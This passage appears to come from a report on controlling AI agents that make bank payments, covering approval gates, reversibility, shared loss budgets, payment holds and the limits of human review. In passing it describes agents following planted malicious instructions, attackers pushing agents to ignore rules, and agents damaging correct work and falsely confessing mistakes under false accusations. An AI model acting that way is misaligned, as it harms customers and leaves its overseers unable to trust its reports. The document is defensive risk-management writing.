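Waghmare and Sufi also tested several common ways of undoing an agent's work. In one test, an agent edited a text file, and someone else then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of this test, restoring the saved copy of the file removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's. Another method compared versions of the file and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, this method stopped and left the file unchanged.

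The same thing happened in a database where an agent created a table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also removed the row. The database looked as it had before the agent acted, so the recovery would have passed a check against the original state. In a bank, restoring Monday's version of a supplier's record could erase the new phone number that a colleague added on Tuesday.

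A safer approach is to save the old value and restore it only if nobody has changed the record since. In the database tests, this undo worked in all four cases where the value was unchanged, and it left the later value in place in the two cases where somebody had changed it.

The same action can also be reversible in one program and not in another. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved plain text, reopening it recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A bank whose agent fills in web forms would need to test the exact browser and form.

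These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to probe particular claims, so they can't show how often undo fails in practice. They still show that a bank should rehearse a recovery with later changes in place before relying on it.

### Building a gate for the supplier agent

The supplier agent has proposed a note, a hold and a $2 million wire. A consequence-based gate can run each action, delay it, require a second approval from someone who didn't prepare it, or prohibit it. The cut-offs below are invented, but they follow from the costs in the previous section.

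#### Step 1: Identify the class

The gate determines an action's class from the tool the agent is calling and the details of the request, not from the agent's description of the action. If it doesn't recognize the tool, it assigns the least reversible class, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does.

Toolmakers' labels are not a reliable substitute. The researchers compared their draft classes with the labels that many tools carry under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. For 20 of 481 tools, the maker's label would have let an action through when the draft class required approval. For another 41, the label would have required approval when the draft class did not.

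Hsu and colleagues recommend listing the classes of action an agent may take and those it may not. The supplier agent may write notes, hold invoices and prepare payments. It may not change permissions, raise its own limits or create other agents, so the gate blocks these actions without further checks.

#### Step 2: Check the amount

If one payment in 200 is wrong and review costs are the same as in the previous section, the cut-off for reviewing a wire with no expected recovery is $5,000. If the bank usually recovers 60% of a mistaken ACH payment, only 40% of the amount is at risk, so the cut-off rises to $12,500.

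The error rate here is an average for the type of payment, so the cut-off doesn't depend on the agent's confidence in a particular invoice. The gate could still require a person to review a payment below the cut-off if the agent's confidence score is low.

#### Step 3: Check the recipient

A payment to an account the bank has used for years is safer than one to an account that changed last week. If 2% of payments to new or recently changed accounts are wrong, the cut-offs fall by three quarters, to $1,250 for a wire and $3,125 for an ACH payment. If the account is on the bank's blocked list, the gate prohibits the payment.

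#### Step 4: Check the recovery window

The gate then accounts for how long the bank would have to fix a mistake and whether it would need anyone else's help. A long correction window is useful only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time. A wire transfer has no such window, so the bank has to do all its checks before sending it.

#### Step 5: Choose the treatment

| Proposed action | Recipient | Recovery window | Treatment |
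|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | Bank staff | Open, with the old version saved | Run |
| Temporary hold on an invoice | Known supplier | Open, but the supplier waits | Run, and end the hold after two days unless a person extends it |
| $3,000 ACH payment | Known account | Five banking days, for certain errors | Run |
| $4,000 ACH payment | Account changed last week | Five banking days, for certain errors | Delay until staff have phoned the supplier |
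| $2 million wire | Known account | None | Second approval |
| $2 million wire | Account changed last week | None | Delay until staff have phoned the supplier, then second approval |
| Payment of any size | Blocked account | Irrelevant | Prohibit |

If two checks call for different treatments, the stricter one applies. A safe recipient doesn't cancel out a dangerous amount.

A bank could instead prohibit its agent from doing anything the bank can't undo, but then the agent couldn't pay most suppliers. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a similar rule on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Their gate searched for steps that would undo each proposed change, scored the sequence by its weakest step and refused the change if the score was too low. The gate improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business.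 Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with the highest airline score did worse in all three businesses, and its score on the shop's tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores measured how well the agents did their tasks, so the study doesn't show how much harm the gate prevented.

The bank must also decide what happens when the gate fails. FedNow offers banks optional checks against a list of blocked accounts and limits on account activity. If a check takes too long, FedNow skips it, logs a warning and continues processing the payment. That keeps instant payments fast, but a bank that relied on FedNow's check alone could pay a blocked account. For irreversible payments, the bank's own gate should hold the payment when a check doesn't finish.

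### Limits on the total

The gate for the supplier agent checks each action separately, so with a cut-off of $5,000, the agent could send 400 wires of $4,900 to known suppliers in a day without review. Together they come to $1.96 million, almost as much as the wire that needed a second approval. If errors are independent and affect one payment in 200, the bank should expect to lose about $9,800. If one fault affects every payment, the bank could lose the whole amount.

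The simplest protection is a cumulative limit on the total value or number of payments over a period. FedNow lets a sending bank set both kinds of limit for an account. Freshfields mentions pre-funded "AI wallets", which let an agent spend up to a fixed budget without approval for each transaction.

#### Counting only what the bank can't recover

A cap on total value counts a refundable deposit the same as a final payment. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a budget that counts only the part of each action's value that the organization is unlikely to get back. All of the organization's agents share this budget, and software outside the agents sets how much each action uses. If an action would take the total over the limit, the software refuses it or sends it to a person.

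The study tested this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000. The organization set a total risk budget of $250,000. On average, it could recover 75% of an order's value, but to be cautious, the software counted 52% of each order against the budget. A $40,000 order therefore used up $20,800. Twelve such orders would nearly exhaust the budget, and the software would refuse the thirteenth. The average loss on those twelve orders would be $120,000, or 48% of the budget.

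Each run of the simulation included a price alert that gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. The study ran it 300 times:

- With limits only on individual orders and on how often each agent could buy, the organization exceeded its total limit every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48.
- With the shared budget, it never exceeded the limit.
- With a circuit breaker that stopped all buying once losses reached the limit, it ended 3% over when it learned of losses instantly. When the news arrived late, it ended at 2.2 times the limit.

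The shared budget also limited an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. It allowed only $459,000 through, no matter how small the orders were, while the limits on individual orders let the full amount through.

In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, the organization could do 1.8 times as much business when purchases counted against its limit by how recoverable they were rather than by face value. A bank that knows which of its payments it can reverse could therefore automate more of them at the same risk.

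#### Where the budget fails

The budget reliably limits losses only if its charges are accurate. When the study halved the charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When attackers could label final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded it in 77% of runs.

Correlated losses were also a problem. In one test, the price alert reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the budget's records showed nothing wrong. Something similar could happen in a bank if a criminal group emptied all its accounts on the same afternoon, because the recovery share would fall for every payment at once.

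The study also looked for correlated behavior in records of agents completing public tests. When agents working on different tasks came across the same malicious instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same outside action. This supports a shared limit, though the records come from tests, not banks.

The budget also delays legitimate work. It allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of those the alert triggered. After that, routine orders had to wait for the budget to reset. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra orders per period restored 93% of this later business and added $75,000 of knowingly accepted risk.

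CASEL's budget increased harm, but it covered only one task and triggered more checks. Mohammadi's budget covers all agents and can block an action outright, but the simulation started with roughly correct charges, which a bank would have to estimate.

### Actions that are dangerous only in combination

A cumulative limit counts similar actions, but an agent can also do harm by combining different ones. The supplier agent might update a supplier's bank details based on an email and then pay an invoice to the account on file. The first action is an internal write that the bank can reverse. The second looks like a payment to a known account. Together, they send money to an account the bank has never checked.

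Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem when several agents work together. One may retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, so together they move money although none could do it alone. Hsu and colleagues recommend classifying the combined action and testing the agents as one system.

For the supplier agent, the gate can record when and how each account number last changed, which is why the table treats recently changed accounts separately. It could also bar the agent that changes an account number from preparing the next payment to that account. This works only if the agent that prepares the payment is independent of the first, since two agents that read the same forged email may both accept it.

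A gate can also tighten its rules once an agent has seen sensitive information. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that, from that point on, required approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of an agent at work, including 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The gate would have asked for approval before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler gate that asked before every write would have done so in 18.

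All 11 extra cases came from treating a web visit as a possible leak, because requesting a page can also send information to whoever runs the site. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter gate required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler one. Both gates averaged about 1.6 requests per run, which is high. The study didn't test whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

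### Delay as a way to make actions reversible

A wire becomes irreversible only when the bank sends it. While it waits in the bank's own queue, staff can cancel it without anyone's permission. Holding a wire before sending it therefore gives the bank time to cancel that the payment system doesn't provide.

A delay reduces losses only if someone finds the mistake in time. A $2 million wire with a 1-in-200 chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $10,000. If someone finds 40% of such mistakes within a day, holding the wire for a day reduces the expected loss to $6,000. During the hold, the bank might search for duplicates or phone the supplier on a number it already has.

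The bank also has to decide what happens when the time runs out. For a large wire, it's safer to hold the payment until a person releases it than to release it automatically, as in the Pix simulation. For a hold on a genuine supplier's invoice, automatic release makes more sense because the wait hurts the supplier.

Queued payments should count toward the cumulative limit as soon as they enter the queue. Otherwise, two agents could each queue a payment that fits within the limit, and the total would exceed it when both went out. Mohammadi's design reserves part of the budget when an agent proposes an action and returns it if the action is canceled.

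#### Staged release

Instead of delaying the whole payment, the bank could send part of it first. Suppose it sends $200,000 of the $2 million and releases the rest after the supplier confirms that the money has arrived. If this reveals 80% of mistakes, the expected loss falls from $10,000 to $2,800:

0.5% × ($200,000 + 20% × $1,800,000) = $2,800

A smaller first payment would reduce the loss further. But the bank must ask for confirmation through contact details it already trusts, because a criminal who supplied the account number would also confirm receipt. The gate should also treat the parts as one payment of $2 million, since an agent could otherwise avoid a second approval by splitting the payment.

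A bank can also start with the step that is easier to reverse when it takes other actions. It can restrict an account before closing it, refer a loan application to a person before refusing it, or keep an outgoing message in a queue for ten minutes before sending it.

#### Slower payments and help from the receiving bank

A bank can also choose a payment system that makes payments easier to reverse. If an invoice isn't due until next week, the agent could pay it by ACH instead of by wire, which would give the bank five banking days to reverse a wrong amount or a duplicate. The agent shouldn't switch to a faster system on its own, because that could remove the recovery window the gate's decision was based on.

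The receiving bank can also delay a FedNow payment by taking more time to decide whether to accept it, if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient isn't entitled to the payment. During that delay, the money has moved between the banks but hasn't reached the recipient, so the receiving bank can still send it back. The sending bank can't count on this because the receiving bank makes the decision.

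#### When waiting doesn't help

Some mistakes take far longer to discover than a bank could reasonably delay a payment. According to UK Finance figures reported by LBC, victims of romance scams make around ten payments on average before they realize what has happened. Holding each payment for a day would give the bank time to question the customer, but the customer might insist that everything was fine.

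A one-day hold on every wire would also delay correct payments. The bank can reduce these delays by reserving the hold for new or recently changed accounts and by checking urgent payments immediately.

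## Whether high confidence can justify an irreversible action

The gates described so far send a $2 million wire to a person because a mistake would cost far more than a review. A stricter position is that an AI system should never take an irreversible action on its own, however confident it is. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A confidence score estimates how often similar cases succeed, not whether this one will.
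2. A wrong irreversible action removes the chance to correct it.
3. When the possible loss is very large, the bank usually can't verify that errors are rare enough to make up for it.
4. Waiting usually keeps the option to act later.

If all four premises hold, a bank that lets its agent act on a high score risks a permanent loss without the evidence to justify it, when it could have waited. Each premise is at least partly true, but they don't apply equally to every irreversible action.

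### A score describes a group of cases

If a bank sends 10,000 refunds of $50, each with a calibrated confidence score of 99.5%, about 50 will go to the wrong person. The bank can't tell which 50, but this hardly matters because the errors cost $2,500, while reviewing every refund would cost $200,000.

A bank that sends only one $2 million wire a year at the same score will lose either nothing or $2 million that year, never the average of $10,000. It can still base the decision on that average, because removing most of a 0.5% chance of losing $2 million is worth paying $20 for, whether the chance comes up once a year or every day.

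A confidence score can't identify which decisions are wrong, but that doesn't show that the bank should ignore the score. An analyst who is right about 99.5% of wires can't tell which wires they got wrong either.

### Losing the chance to correct a mistake

*Revisable by Design* (2026) examines how far an agent can undo its earlier actions when a new instruction makes them wrong. Reading a record leaves nothing to undo, and an action with an exact inverse takes one more step to reverse. If the agent can only compensate for an action, some loss always remains, and if it can't compensate at all, the effect is permanent. If 90% of the actions in a 20-step task are fully reversible, on average at least two would not be. The paper suggests moving irreversible steps later in the task. For the supplier agent, that means matching the purchase order and checking the account before paying.

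An early mistake can also spoil the steps that follow it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the harm from a wrong irreversible action includes all its later consequences, because the action limits which corrections are still possible. Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice, closes the purchase order and tells the real supplier that the money is on its way. Staff can reopen the order and apologize, but the bank must pay twice or lose the supplier.

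Taken literally, though, this premise is too broad. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. In that sense, the hour an analyst spends on a review is also an irreversible loss.

Whether an action can be reversed is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. A $5 wire to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, but it would not be worth paying $20 to prevent the loss. A bank can lift a freeze on a company's payroll account, but by then hundreds of people may have missed their wages. Waghmare and Sufi therefore use reversibility alongside judgments about severity and permission, not in place of them.

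### How much evidence a very large loss requires

With the costs used earlier, a bank can skip the review of a $2 million wire only if fewer than 1.25 such wires in 100,000 go wrong. A confidence score of 99.999% would meet that standard if it were accurate, so the bank needs evidence that it is.

Suppose the bank has checked *n* independent cases and found no errors. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. After 300 wire transfers with no errors, an error rate of 1% is therefore still plausible.

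The bank needs 240,000 error-free cases (3 ÷ 0.0000125) to support a limit of 1.25 in 100,000. If it finds one error, it needs about 380,000 cases. The table applies the same calculation to other losses, again assuming that a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. The yearly volumes are invented.

| Loss if wrong | Highest error rate that justifies skipping review | Clean cases needed | Payments of this size per year | Time to collect them |
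|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 100,000 | 2 days |
| $50,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 20,000 | 4 months |
| $400,000 | 0.00625% | 48,000 | 4,000 | 12 years |
| $2,000,000 | 0.00125% | 240,000 | 500 | 480 years |

The number of cases needed grows in proportion to the loss, but large payments are rarer than small ones. The bank must also allow time for errors to come to light.

The cases also have to be comparable. Hsu and colleagues tie the evidence about an agent to one exact configuration, so a new model, a new tool or wider permissions can invalidate it. If the bank in the table changes its model every six months, it never accumulates more than 250 error-free wires of $2 million with the same model. That record supports an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate, which is almost 1,000 times too high.

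The bank could add smaller payments to the count, but only if errors are equally common among them. That may not be true, because criminals have more to gain from large payments. The bank could also run old invoices through the new model, which would produce thousands of cases in a day, but none would contain attacks invented since then.

#### Is the standard too strict?

A bank might reasonably settle for less than 95% certainty. If it starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its best estimate of the rate after *n* clean cases is about 1/*n*. It would then need 80,000 clean wires instead of 240,000, which would still take 160 years.

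There might also be good reasons to start with a much lower estimate of the risk. Perhaps the account has received payments for ten years, and separate software has confirmed that the account number hasn't changed. The payment history and the software check, rather than the model's confidence, can then justify releasing a payment.

Nobody could verify a human reviewer to this standard either, but the bank doesn't need to, because the reviewer checks the agent's work instead of replacing it. If the expected loss on the wire is $10,000, a $20 review is worth its cost if the reviewer catches one of every 500 errors. The bank can test for that by planting a few hundred false invoices. It therefore needs very little evidence to justify keeping the review, but would need evidence about extremely rare events to justify skipping it.

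This is the best support for the strict position, but it applies only to large losses. For a $5,000 wire, 600 cases without an error are enough. A bank with that record can let the agent send such wires without human approval, even though they are irreversible.

### The value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out the value of postponing a decision that can't be reversed. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) examined when to develop land whose benefits are uncertain. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) discussed a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forest. If planners wait, they can learn more about what the forest is worth and still build later. The value of keeping that choice open is called the option value, or quasi-option value.

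A payment works the same way. Suppose the agent proposes a $2 million wire today, and there is a 0.5% chance that the account belongs to a criminal. If the account is genuine, paying today is worth $40,000 to the bank, because the supplier will deliver equipment at a good price. Paying tomorrow is worth $39,500. The bank could call the supplier tomorrow and find out for certain whether the account is genuine.

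| Choice | Genuine account (99.5%) | Criminal's account (0.5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay today | +$40,000 | −$2,000,000 | $29,800 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait a day, then pay without phoning | +$39,500 | −$2,000,000 | $29,300 |
| Wait a day, phone, then decide | +$39,500 | $0 | $39,300 |

The option value is the difference between the last two rows, $10,000. After subtracting the cost of the delay, waiting is worth about $9,500 more than paying today. A bank that compared only "pay today" with "never pay" would mistakenly send the wire. Henry proved more generally that decision-makers who replace an uncertain future with its average take irreversible actions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

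*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value in this sense is never negative. New information can't make the bank's best choice worse, since the bank could always ignore it. But option value exists only if waiting brings information. In the third row, the bank waits without phoning and is $500 worse off than if it had paid at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

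In this example, waiting for the phone call is worthwhile if the call reveals more than about 5% of criminal accounts.

High enough confidence can still justify an irreversible payment, although option value raises the confidence the bank needs. If the chance of a criminal account were 0.01%, the option value would be only $200 and the bank should pay today. This follows the rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) to commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of waiting. Here the two are equal at a confidence of about 99.975%, which would take 12,000 clean cases to verify.

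*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for waiting holds widely, but not when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for larger ones later. For example, a tenant whose rent is due tonight may prefer a slightly risky payment now to a safe one tomorrow.

### Is irreversibility only a larger loss?

These calculations all express irreversibility in money. If a bank can't recover a wire, the loss is $2 million instead of, say, $800,000. If acting now gives up an option worth $10,000, the bank can add that to the cost of acting. A skeptic could conclude that irreversibility needs no special treatment, and that a consequence-based gate is just a confidence threshold that rises with the stakes.

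Engineers have built gates that treat it this way. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes one for software that repairs failing computer systems. It gives each action a reversibility score from 0 to 1 and estimates its reach, meaning how much of the system it could disturb. It then combines the two:

score = 1 − (reach ÷ largest reach) × (1 − reversibility)

Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically. Rolling back a configuration change has a reversibility of 0.90, so it qualifies even at maximum reach. A restart has a reversibility of 0.10, so it qualifies only if its reach is less than about 44% of the maximum.

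The formula measures an action's reach relative to the largest action under consideration at the time, which is a weakness a bank should avoid. A restart that affects 20 machines scores 0.10 if no other option would affect more, but 0.82 if another option would affect 100. A bank using the same formula could release a $2 million wire because a $10 million wire was in the same batch.

The skeptic is right about most everyday banking. A threshold that varies with the stakes does better than a ban on irreversible actions when a bank knows roughly what an error costs, has enough cases to measure the error rate and could easily absorb the loss. Such a threshold lets the agent send $3,000 wires to known suppliers, which a ban would stop. But adopting it means accepting the main objection to an ordinary confidence threshold, which is that the confidence required should depend on the consequences.

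A fixed rule that the agent may never take an action alone does better in three situations.

#### The bank doesn't know the loss

Suppose an agent might email a customer file to the wrong company. The harm could be $10,000 or $10 million, depending on who reads the file and what they do with it. With the usual review costs, the threshold would be 99.75% for the smaller loss and 99.99975% for the larger one. The bank can't confidently choose a threshold from that range, but, as with the large wire, it doesn't need an exact figure to see that a $20 review is worthwhile.

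Some harms are also hard to express in money. Sunstein distinguishes option value from a second meaning of irreversibility, in which the thing lost is different in kind from anything that could replace it, as when a species goes extinct. Such a loss isn't infinitely bad, but a price doesn't capture all of what was lost. A customer whose bank reveals their address to a violent former partner has suffered this kind of harm.

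#### The loss would ruin the bank

Suppose an automated action saves a bank $1,000 each time, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $600 million, which is more than the bank's capital. The expected loss is $600 per use, so a rule based on averages approves the action every time. After 100,000 uses, the bank is $40 million ahead on average, but there is a 9.5% chance that it has failed. After a million uses, that chance is 63%. A failed bank can't make up the loss on later transactions, so it needs a limit on the size of automated actions that applies however high the confidence score is.

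#### Somebody can manipulate the score

If a criminal can push an agent's confidence above any threshold, raising the threshold won't help, so the gate has to depend on something the criminal can't influence.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a related problem, in which users falsely accuse an AI agent of making a mistake and the agent damages correct work while trying to fix it. One remedy was a gate that blocked irreversible actions, such as deletions and rollbacks, until the agent cited new, verifiable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. With the models GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, the gate reduced this over-correction by about 72%, although the agents still confessed to many mistakes they hadn't made.

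A written instruction to present evidence first did nearly as well as the gate, reducing over-correction by 69%, and it left fewer false confessions. The gate's advantage in this test was therefore small. A bank would still have reason to prefer the gate, because an attacker might persuade an agent to ignore an instruction but can't disable the gate the same way, since it is separate software.

### When review and recovery are not enough

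Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that for some harms no amount of detection or recovery is enough, and a firm must make the action that causes them impossible. Their proof uses expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

In one illustration, a catastrophic action costs at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.59% of an agent's sessions. These sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in that worst 1% is at least 59% of $50,000, or $29,500. The firm's limit for this average is $2,500. Even if better detection and recovery reduce all other losses to zero, the catastrophic actions alone exceed the limit. In the cheapest solution that met all the limits, the firm made about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible.

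The result depends on the assumption that review can't stop the catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers can block some share of these actions, the minimum loss shrinks by the same share. In their simulation, most catastrophes cost more than $50,000, and the average loss in the worst 1% was about $148,000. Reviewers would have to stop about 98% of catastrophic actions to bring that average below $2,500, which would be difficult but possible.

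A second proof covers monitoring over time. If an irreversible event happens at random once every 1,000 days on average, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding monitors or making them react faster doesn't change this figure. The proof assumes that the event is instantaneous and that monitoring doesn't affect how often it happens, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The result still applies to an alarm that goes off after a wire transfer has been sent.

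The result doesn't describe approval before the wire leaves. Nagaraj and Lee count a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a staged release as prevention, because each gives somebody time to stop the action. The queue and second approval for the supplier agent's wire would both qualify. The result therefore supports preventing the agent from releasing large wires on its own, but not banning large wires.

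The researchers give trading as an example. A trading desk sets a limit at the gateway to the exchange so that the trading system can't send an oversized order, rather than relying on spotting the order after it has gone through.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that a hard limit is not equivalent to a very large penalty, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty and lead the rule to approve the action. Firms that want to rule out an action entirely have to keep it outside the calculation. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, so a bank would still have to decide which of its own actions to exclude.

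### When waiting does the harm

The argument for waiting holds only if the bank can wait safely. The OECD chapter describes two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and waiting loses the chance to prevent the warming that happens in the meantime. Banks face the same problem on a smaller scale.

#### Declining a card payment

A bank must answer a shop's card terminal within moments, or the customer can't pay. Approving and declining are both automatic actions with consequences, so the bank isn't choosing between acting and waiting.

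Most wrong approvals and wrong refusals are small, and the bank or the customer can repair many of them. The bank may recover a fraudulent purchase through a chargeback, and a customer can often retry a declined card after confirming the purchase by text message. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as a declined card at the last petrol station before a long drive. A bank that banned its model from taking any irreversible action on its own would have to shut down its card business. Its staff can instead decide beforehand how large a payment the model may approve and how a customer can quickly reverse a wrong refusal.

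#### Stopping a suspected scam

A customer asks to send $8,000 to a new payee, and the model thinks it might be a scam. Releasing the money is hard to undo, but holding it for a few hours usually isn't. Suppose the hold costs a genuine customer $50 in inconvenience and gives the bank time to stop half of all scams. Holding is worthwhile when:

chance of a scam × 50% × $8,000 > chance it is genuine × $50

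Holding a payment is better than releasing it whenever the chance of a scam is above about 1.2%. The bank should therefore hold the payment automatically even if the model is 98% confident that it's genuine, because that leaves a 2% chance of a scam. An autonomous action can be sensible at low confidence if it is easier to undo than the alternative.

If a customer has a deadline and missing it would cost $5,000, the same hold is worthwhile only if the chance of a scam is above 56%.

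#### Freezing an account

If criminals are emptying an account at $2,000 an hour and the model puts the chance of a takeover at 30%, each hour spent waiting for an analyst costs $600 on average. An immediate freeze does the customer little harm in the first hour, but by the third day they may have missed a rent payment and been unable to buy food.

The bank can let the system freeze the account immediately and require a person to review the freeze within hours. The freeze shouldn't expire automatically if nobody reviews it, as a hold on a supplier's invoice might, because the thief could then regain access to the account. The bank could limit the harm by letting long-standing payments such as rent continue during the freeze.

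#### Filing a report by a deadline

When a bank has to report suspected money laundering, waiting is useful at first because investigators can collect more evidence. That benefit ends at the deadline, and the bank can't undo the effects of either a late report or a mistaken one.

An AI system can draft the report on the first day and send it to a person well before the deadline. With a 30-day limit, the routing system might send the report to an investigator by day 10 and to a manager by day 20 if it is still undecided. The bank should not treat a lack of response as a decision not to file.

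### How scale changes the answer

A system that is 99.9% accurate makes about 1,000 errors in a million payments. If each error costs $50, the total is about $50,000, or five cents a payment, while reviewing every payment would cost $20 million. If the errors are independent, the bank can also predict the total well, because 95% of such batches will contain between about 940 and 1,060 errors. It can treat the loss as an ordinary running cost or insure against it, even if it never recovers any of the money.

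Losses on large payments don't average out as reliably. A bank that sends 200 wires of $2 million at 99.5% accuracy should expect one error. There is a 37% chance of no errors and an 8% chance of at least three, which would cost $6 million or more. An insurer could pool that risk across many banks if their errors are unrelated.

Even a slight correlation between errors can undermine this kind of pooling. If errors are independent, the number in a batch of a million payments typically varies by about 32 either side of 1,000. If the correlation between any two payments' errors is only 0.001, the typical variation rises to about 1,000. The average is still 1,000 errors, but the bank has to be ready for several thousand.

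Nagaraj and Lee prove that when many agents share a model, a flaw in that model leaves a risk that doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. An insurer that covered 50 banks using the same model could receive claims from all of them in the same week. Higher average accuracy would make this less likely only if it also made shared flaws rarer.

Pooling also protects only the bank. It can spread the losses from 1,000 errors over a million payments, but each affected customer bears the full cost of one error until the bank repays it. Repayment can correct a misdirected $50, but it can't undo the disclosure of 1,000 customers' account details to strangers.

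## Whether human review catches the errors

A person reviews the supplier agent's $2 million wire because the bank expects a reviewer to notice if something is wrong. Most of the calculations so far assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and the CASEL simulation assumed that approval removes 96%. A reviewer who catches 96% of errors cuts the wire's expected loss from $10,000 to $400, but one who catches 20% cuts it only to $8,000.

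### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to follow wrong advice. An analyst might pass a forged invoice because the agent did not flag it, or block a genuine supplier because the agent wrongly flagged its invoice as forged.

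Reviewers leave some errors uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The report describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favorably. A bank can create the same problem if its software lets analysts approve a payment with one click but requires them to write a paragraph to reject it.

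Fatigue and familiarity also affect whether reviewers catch errors. Hsu and colleagues draw on research into automation, including self-driving cars, and conclude that people who supervise a system that usually works tend to become slow and disengaged and to approve its decisions by reflex.

A more accurate agent can make reviewers worse at catching errors, because they see fewer of them. If an analyst reviews 60 payments a day and one in 200 is wrong, they see an error about every three working days. If one in 10,000 is wrong, they see one about every eight months. Almost every check is then unnecessary, and the analyst gets little practice at recognizing a bad payment.

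*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of rare errors on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked documents that another AI had drafted. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors when it could look up no facts, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it could choose how much to check, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, depending on whether the stated error rate made checking worthwhile. It missed more errors when they were rare, but only because it checked less. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The test is not direct evidence about people, but an analyst with a daily quota has a similar reason to skip checks.

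### What experiments with people have found

Some of the most worrying results come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the rating was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If bank analysts caught between 19.8% and 45.5% of wrong wires, the expected loss on the $2 million wire would still be about $5,500 to $8,000.

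Wrong advice may mislead reviewers whether it comes from a machine or a person. The same paper cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A second approver who can see that a colleague has already approved a payment may therefore be biased too.

Fraud analysts may be less prone to automation bias than the people tested in many studies. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on work like their own, and the studies that did find bias in such conditions found much less of it.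 But the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were also experts doing familiar work, and they still showed automation bias.

#### Lending decisions

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment closest to banking, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. In the banking version, members of the public had earlier received a small loan, which tripled in value, and had chosen how much to repay. The bankers then chose one borrower to lend to from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid.

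Some participants decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favored women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning and the power to override the AI did not prevent this.

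Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Reviewers can therefore reject a lot of good advice and still adopt a system's bias, so a high override rate doesn't prove that review is working.

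#### When review works well

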